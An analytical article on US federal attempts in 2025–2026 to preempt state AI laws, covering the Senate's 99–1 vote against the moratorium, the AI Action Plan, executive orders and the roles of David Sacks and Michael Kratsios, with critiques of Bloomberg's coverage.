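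Opponents feared losing protections that people already had. Jan Schakowsky, a senior House Democrat, said companies would be free to ignore privacy rules and "let deepfakes spread". Blackburn wanted to save Tennessee's Elvis Act, which forbids using AI to mimic musicians' voices without their consent. Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reported that state lawmakers of both parties from Texas, Virginia and Utah also objected. It quoted the Virginia Democrat Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who called the moratorium "reckless and irresponsible".

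After the vote, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, made the strongest objection, which was that the moratorium would have halted state laws "all without any federal replacement". The bill would not have created a national standard, though many supporters said they wanted one and Lutnick claimed, in a post that the Center for American Progress quoted, that the bill would create it. States that accepted the moratorium would have stopped enforcing their AI laws, and for up to ten years industry would have had less reason to ask Congress for federal ones. Carson's objection is compatible with preemption as part of a substantive federal law, which is roughly what Wang had asked for in April.

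### What Sacks and Kratsios did

Bloomberg reported that David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's two main technology advisers, had "publicly and privately praised the idea" of a moratorium on state AI laws. Sacks called the moratorium the "correct small government position" and wrote on X that conservatives should support a "moderate and innovation-friendly" set of federal rules.

Kratsios was more guarded, at least in the remarks that Bloomberg printed. At Bloomberg's technology conference in San Francisco in early June, he said a patchwork of state rules had "significant downsides". He favored a national standard, which is not quite the same as supporting a ten-year freeze without one. He said a standard would help smaller technology companies, which makes sense if legal costs are largely fixed, since a small firm has less revenue to cover them.

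A spokesperson for Kratsios's office, OSTP, told Bloomberg that the office had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill. This does not contradict the report of private praise, since officials can praise an idea without negotiating the text. But Birnbaum and Seddiq did not say whom the two advisers had spoken to in private or what they had asked for, so readers cannot judge how much the denial covers.

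By 1 July, Bloomberg was no longer making the distinction. Its story on the vote, which Accounting Today ran in full as *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, described a loss for "White House officials who pushed the measure" and named both Kratsios and Sacks as supporters. It did not repeat OSTP's denial. Bloomberg had published stronger evidence that Sacks pushed the measure than that Kratsios did.

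Bloomberg also missed a conflict-of-interest question that its earlier reporting had raised. The June story called the ban a top priority for venture capital firms and identified Sacks only as the White House AI and crypto czar. In December 2024, Bloomberg had reported that he was staying with his venture firm, Craft. It is unclear whether Craft stood to gain from the ban, but the story should have mentioned his continuing tie to the firm.

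Trump took no public side in the argument, although advocates had pressed him for a statement, according to Bloomberg. His silence may have made it easier for Republican senators to drop a provision that his advisers liked.

### The compromise and the vote

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz. The pause would last five years instead of ten and apply to states that wanted part of the $500 million. It would exempt state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights (a person's control over the use of their name, voice or image), according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. The last exemption was meant to protect the Elvis Act. The Decoder's *US Senate moves to block state AI laws for five years*, which cited Bloomberg on the importance of the Elvis Act, said the deal had probably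 secured enough votes.

The exemptions covered only state laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase quoted in Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. A company facing a child-safety law could have argued in court that the law burdened its AI product too heavily. Cantwell attacked the deal as "a brand-new shield against litigation" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

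Blackburn abandoned her compromise late on Monday, News From The States reported. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state AI laws.

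She then joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican Susan Collins of Maine on an amendment to remove the moratorium. It passed 99–1 early on Tuesday 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced his retirement two days before, cast the only vote against it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog.

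Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), published by 7:05 that morning in Washington, described the result as "overwhelming opposition". More Republicans supported the idea than the count suggests. Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, as Bloomberg reported. So did Thune, who a week earlier had expected "some version" of it to survive. Many senators probably voted to remove the ban because they thought it could no longer pass. The opposition was still broad, and included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, whom the Bloomberg story did not mention.

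Bloomberg also made a small error in the story when it wrote that the ban would have barred states that took the money "from passing AI legislation". The moratorium restricted enforcement, so a legislature could still have passed a law and waited for the pause to end.

Bloomberg correctly predicted in May that the ban would not become law through this bill, but it was wrong about the reason. The parliamentarian had cleared a revised version on condition that it affected only the new fund. The ban failed because its sponsor could not hold a majority together, even though his party controlled the Senate.

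### Why Bloomberg Law wrote of a five-year ban

Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported on 2 July that the Senate had failed "to include a five-year ban" in the tax bill. Other accounts of the same vote give ten years. The five-year figure almost certainly comes from the Cruz–Blackburn deal, which was the last version under negotiation but never replaced the text in the bill. The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's office.

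Bloomberg Law's sentence is defensible if it refers to the failed compromise, since the Senate did not include a five-year ban either. But it would mislead readers who had not followed the weekend's negotiations. Bloomberg's story on the vote could not have corrected them, because it did not say how long the ban would have lasted.

The same article cited an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws related to automation. The laws ranged from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles. This is a wider category than the AI laws that Bloomberg had counted in "dozens". The estimate fits the House's unconditional ban better than the Senate's final text, under which the number of blocked laws would have depended on which states accepted the money.

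State lawmakers told Bloomberg Law they remained on guard against another attempt, and the newsroom expected the industry to keep lobbying for one. In March 2026, Kratsios was again urging Congress to set a national standard, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump’s AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026).

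## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and what followed

Three weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote, the White House took up state AI laws again, this time without Congress. On 23 July 2025 it published the AI Action Plan, which Trump had called for in January. The plan came out a day after the deadline for submitting it to him. Bloomberg called it the administration's most significant policy directive on AI.

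Bloomberg's story is available in two different reprints. A trade site for accountants carried the fuller one, *White House Announces AI Policy to Spur U.S. Development* (Lai and Davalos, 2025). The Insurance Journal version, *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* (Lai, 2025), lacks the sections on regulation and China but has more on electricity.

### Permits, power and chips

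Bloomberg's story opened with looser regulation and more energy for data centers. The White House wanted to overhaul permitting and "streamline" environmental standards so that companies could build faster. The plan itself recommends new categorical exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which let agencies approve a type of project without a full environmental review. It would also open federal land to data centers and the power plants that supply them.

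To show why power mattered, Lai cited a forecast from BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, that data centers would account for 8.6 percent of US electricity demand by 2035, up from 3.5 percent. The Energy Department had already used emergency authority to keep open two power plants due to close.

The plan would give priority to connecting "dispatchable" power sources to the grid, meaning plants whose output operators can raise or lower on demand. Both reprints mistakenly use the word "detachable", which obscures the plan's preference for gas, nuclear and geothermal plants over wind and solar farms, whose output depends on the weather.

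On exports, the Commerce Department would invite companies to propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, software, models and applications for approved allies. Federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help with the deals. The plan aimed to get other countries to build on American technology before they could choose a Chinese alternative.

The White House also wanted stronger controls on chip exports to China. Bloomberg reported that the administration would put new location-verification features in advanced chips to show whether they had ended up in the wrong country. The plan itself recommends only that agencies explore the use of "new and existing" features.

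Lai and Davalos noted that little more than a week earlier the administration had eased its April restrictions on selling some Nvidia and AMD chips to China, as part of a trade understanding that restarted Chinese rare-earth shipments. Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling Nvidia's H20 chip would keep China's Huawei from taking more of the market. Their argument is coherent but somewhat at odds with a plan to restrict chip sales.

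### What the plan said about state funding

Bloomberg's opening sentence said the plan urged the government to withhold funds from states with burdensome AI rules. The plan's wording is narrower. It opposes sending AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but says Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

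The White House budget office would work with agencies that run "AI-related discretionary funding programs". The agencies would consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding money, and limit the award if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding". Lai and Davalos quoted most of that last phrase later in their article, so the reprint for accountants gives a fair account to anyone who reads to the end. The Insurance Journal reprint includes only the blunter statement from the opening, and neither reprint mentions the protection for prudent laws.

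This was a much weaker tool than the failed moratorium because it did not suspend any state law and applied only where an agency already had discretion over the money. But the plan did not define "burdensome", so a state legislature could not know in advance which laws might cost it a grant. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its work, a request that neither reprint reports. The evaluation might have given the government another way to challenge those rules.

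### Three authors, and the passages on safety

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan. Bloomberg repeated its January mistake of describing the plan, due within six months, as an assignment Trump had given to Sacks alone. It said Kratsios and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had joined Sacks in shaping the policy. It quoted Rubio praising the plan but identified him only as secretary of state. He was also acting national security adviser, the third official to whom the January order had assigned the work, so Bloomberg was quoting one of the plan's authors without telling its readers.

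The reprints barely touch on the plan's treatment of AI risks. Lai and Davalos wrote of "security measures" against foreign adversaries and reported that the White House wanted references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from federal risk-management guidance. They did not report that the same document concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". The plan recommends a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems:

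- interpretability, or working out why a model produces a given output
- control, or keeping a system within the limits people set for it
- robustness against deliberate attempts to make it fail

Under the plan, the former AI Safety Institute, by then renamed, would also evaluate the most powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Laboratories that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Biden's order covered most of the same dangers. The main difference is that Trump's officials would test models in partnership with developers, and companies would have no duty to report.

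These were recommendations, mostly without budgets or dates, and Bloomberg's readers probably cared more about chips and power. But a reader of either reprint would wrongly conclude that the White House had dropped the subject of AI safety.

### The three orders

Bloomberg published its story before Trump spoke that evening, and expected him to sign "a handful" of executive orders. He signed three:

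- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* offered faster reviews and financial support to large projects, including AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land for data centers.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the export program.
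- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

Lai and Davalos had correctly previewed the orders on exports and on neutral models. The neutrality order rests on the government's buying power, so it does not apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. Bloomberg had wrongly said that Biden's reporting requirement rested on the same power. The neutrality order is also milder than its title suggests, because a vendor can satisfy part of it by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers.

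### Critics and defenders of the plan

The fuller reprint quotes only Trump, Sacks and Rubio, all from the plan or prepared statements. Any skepticism in it comes from the reporters. Besides the chip sales, they noted that the plan called for more investment in research while the administration was slashing grants to leading universities.

Dozens of labor, consumer and environmental groups had already put out a rival "People's AI Action Plan", objecting to technology and oil lobbyists writing the rules. Bloomberg's reporting gave them some support. It said that Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios had spent months gathering detailed input from AI companies and other industry leaders. But Bloomberg did not mention that the White House had also asked the public for comments and received more than 10,000.

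The AI company Anthropic praised the plan's support for infrastructure, safety research and testing, but opposed the H20 sales and wanted the law to require developers to publish their safety practices. This criticism seems to me the stronger one, because Anthropic accepts the aim of staying ahead of China and questions whether the plan's methods serve it.

Trump and Sacks defended the plan on grounds of national security and growth. Trump called American technological dominance a "national security imperative", and Sacks promised to put American workers at the center and to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI". Neither statement addresses the objection that most of the plan's safety measures depended on companies' cooperation.

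### The defense bill and the December order

The plan could not override state laws because that requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. Trump had stayed out of the argument over the moratorium in the summer. He joined it on 18 November, when he called on Congress in a Truth Social post to pass a federal standard and suggested using the annual defense policy bill, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported.

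Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described the campaign behind the post. Citing people familiar with the discussions, it reported that Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading the campaign, which mainly targeted rules emerging in New York and California. Congress passes a defense bill every year, which makes it attractive for provisions that might fail alone. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the bill, but senators can filibuster it, so Republicans would have needed some Democratic votes.

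On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. Birnbaum and Sheehey reported in *Tech industry drive to block state AI laws hits wall in Congress* that the coalition "appears to have failed", which proved correct. Lawmakers on the defense committees of both chambers had resisted the effort. Some of the proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, partly answering the complaint in July that the moratorium offered no replacement.

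The full text, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), quotes Scalise and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who said "both sides are kind of dug in". It quotes nobody from the winning side. It lists the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz among the losers but, like Bloomberg's June story, leaves out Sacks's venture firm, Craft. Bloomberg thought lawmakers would probably try again the next year, and they did.

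Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported on 5 December that an executive order the White House had floated in November was under consideration again. Trump signed it on 11 December. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) gives the order's title as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of the federal broadband fund, which Senate Republicans had tried to use for the same purpose in June. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a law for Congress.

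An executive order binds federal officials, not state legislatures, so every state law stayed in force unless a judge blocked it or the state gave way. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal preemption effort since then for roughly this reason, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat to funding could still make a legislature hesitate, which may have been much of its purpose.

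### The framework of March 2026

The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new federal agency to write rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) also reported that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits, ban government intervention in AI content, and avoid requiring companies to license training material. Bloomberg warned that a lack of consensus could doom the effort.

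This time Bloomberg covered the critics in a separate story. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), published the same day, reported that lawmakers from states with leading AI laws attacked the proposal to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination rules. The story pointed to a conflict with Republican as well as Democratic states. One of its examples, a 2024 Colorado law, had not yet taken effect.

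Kratsios argued for the framework the following Tuesday, telling Bloomberg Government's readers that innovators needed certainty and that "it's something that only Congress can provide". He listed protecting children, sparing households higher utility bills and safeguarding intellectual property among the framework's priorities. His remark about Congress also amounts to an admission that the December order had limits. He had been told to follow up that order with legislation.

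Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave a federal standard "long odds" in April because Congress also had to deal with the Iran war, government funding and the approaching midterm elections. Congress has not passed a standard since then.

### Sacks leaves the White House post

On 26 March, two days after Kratsios's appeal, Sacks announced on Bloomberg Television that he had used up his 130 days as a special government employee. That limit works out to an average of two and a half days a week, which fits Bloomberg's earlier report that he would split his time between Washington and Silicon Valley.

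Sacks moved to PCAST, the president's outside council of science advisers, as co-chair with Kratsios. Trump had appointed the council's first members only the day before, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). PCAST can study questions and make recommendations, but it cannot write rules. Sacks gave up less formal power than the change of title suggests, since he had no legal authority as czar either. Kratsios, a full-time official with no limit on the days he could work, kept his office and its staff.

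Sacks's business ties remained an issue after he left. In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) cites a Utah company filing showing that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that campaigns for lighter AI rules, are senior executives at Craft. The filing does not show that Sacks directs the group.

### A bipartisan draft and a rival effort

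In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They explained it in a joint opinion article for Bloomberg Law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, compared with ten in the House bill of 2025. In exchange, certain developers would have to address risks before releasing their models. This is much closer to a bargain than the 2025 moratorium was, because federal rules would replace the state laws.

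Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported four days later that the administration and its allies in Congress were preparing a separate package, and described the Obernolte–Trahan draft as an unlikely vehicle for preemption. A spokesperson denied that the package would override all state laws on AI or child safety. Jung, of the technology policy group TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

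Days before the draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported. The order revived, in voluntary form, part of what he had canceled in January 2025. The Commerce Department has since reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

### Federal policy in December 2026

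Washington still relies mainly on companies to police themselves. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported that in September Trump called fears that superintelligence threatens humanity a hoax and refused to slow development. At the end of that month he announced a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its co-chair Scott Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would rest on "a static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, until mid-February 2027. It could still recommend dividing regulation among several agencies.

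Sacks and Kratsios both retain influence over that work, though the AP named neither as a member. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned PCAST to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Sacks, who went to co-chair PCAST, told CBS News in September about those dangers, "I think this is becoming a panic." Kratsios still directs OSTP and reportedly helps manage the federal center that tests AI models. On 6 November, Trump reassigned his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who was one of the people the task force reported to. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described her as the official who had coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months.

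Congress has not overridden state AI laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that the November midterms brought in members more inclined to regulate, but that the president could veto any bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. If one passes, it will probably regulate developers more heavily than the White House asked for in March.
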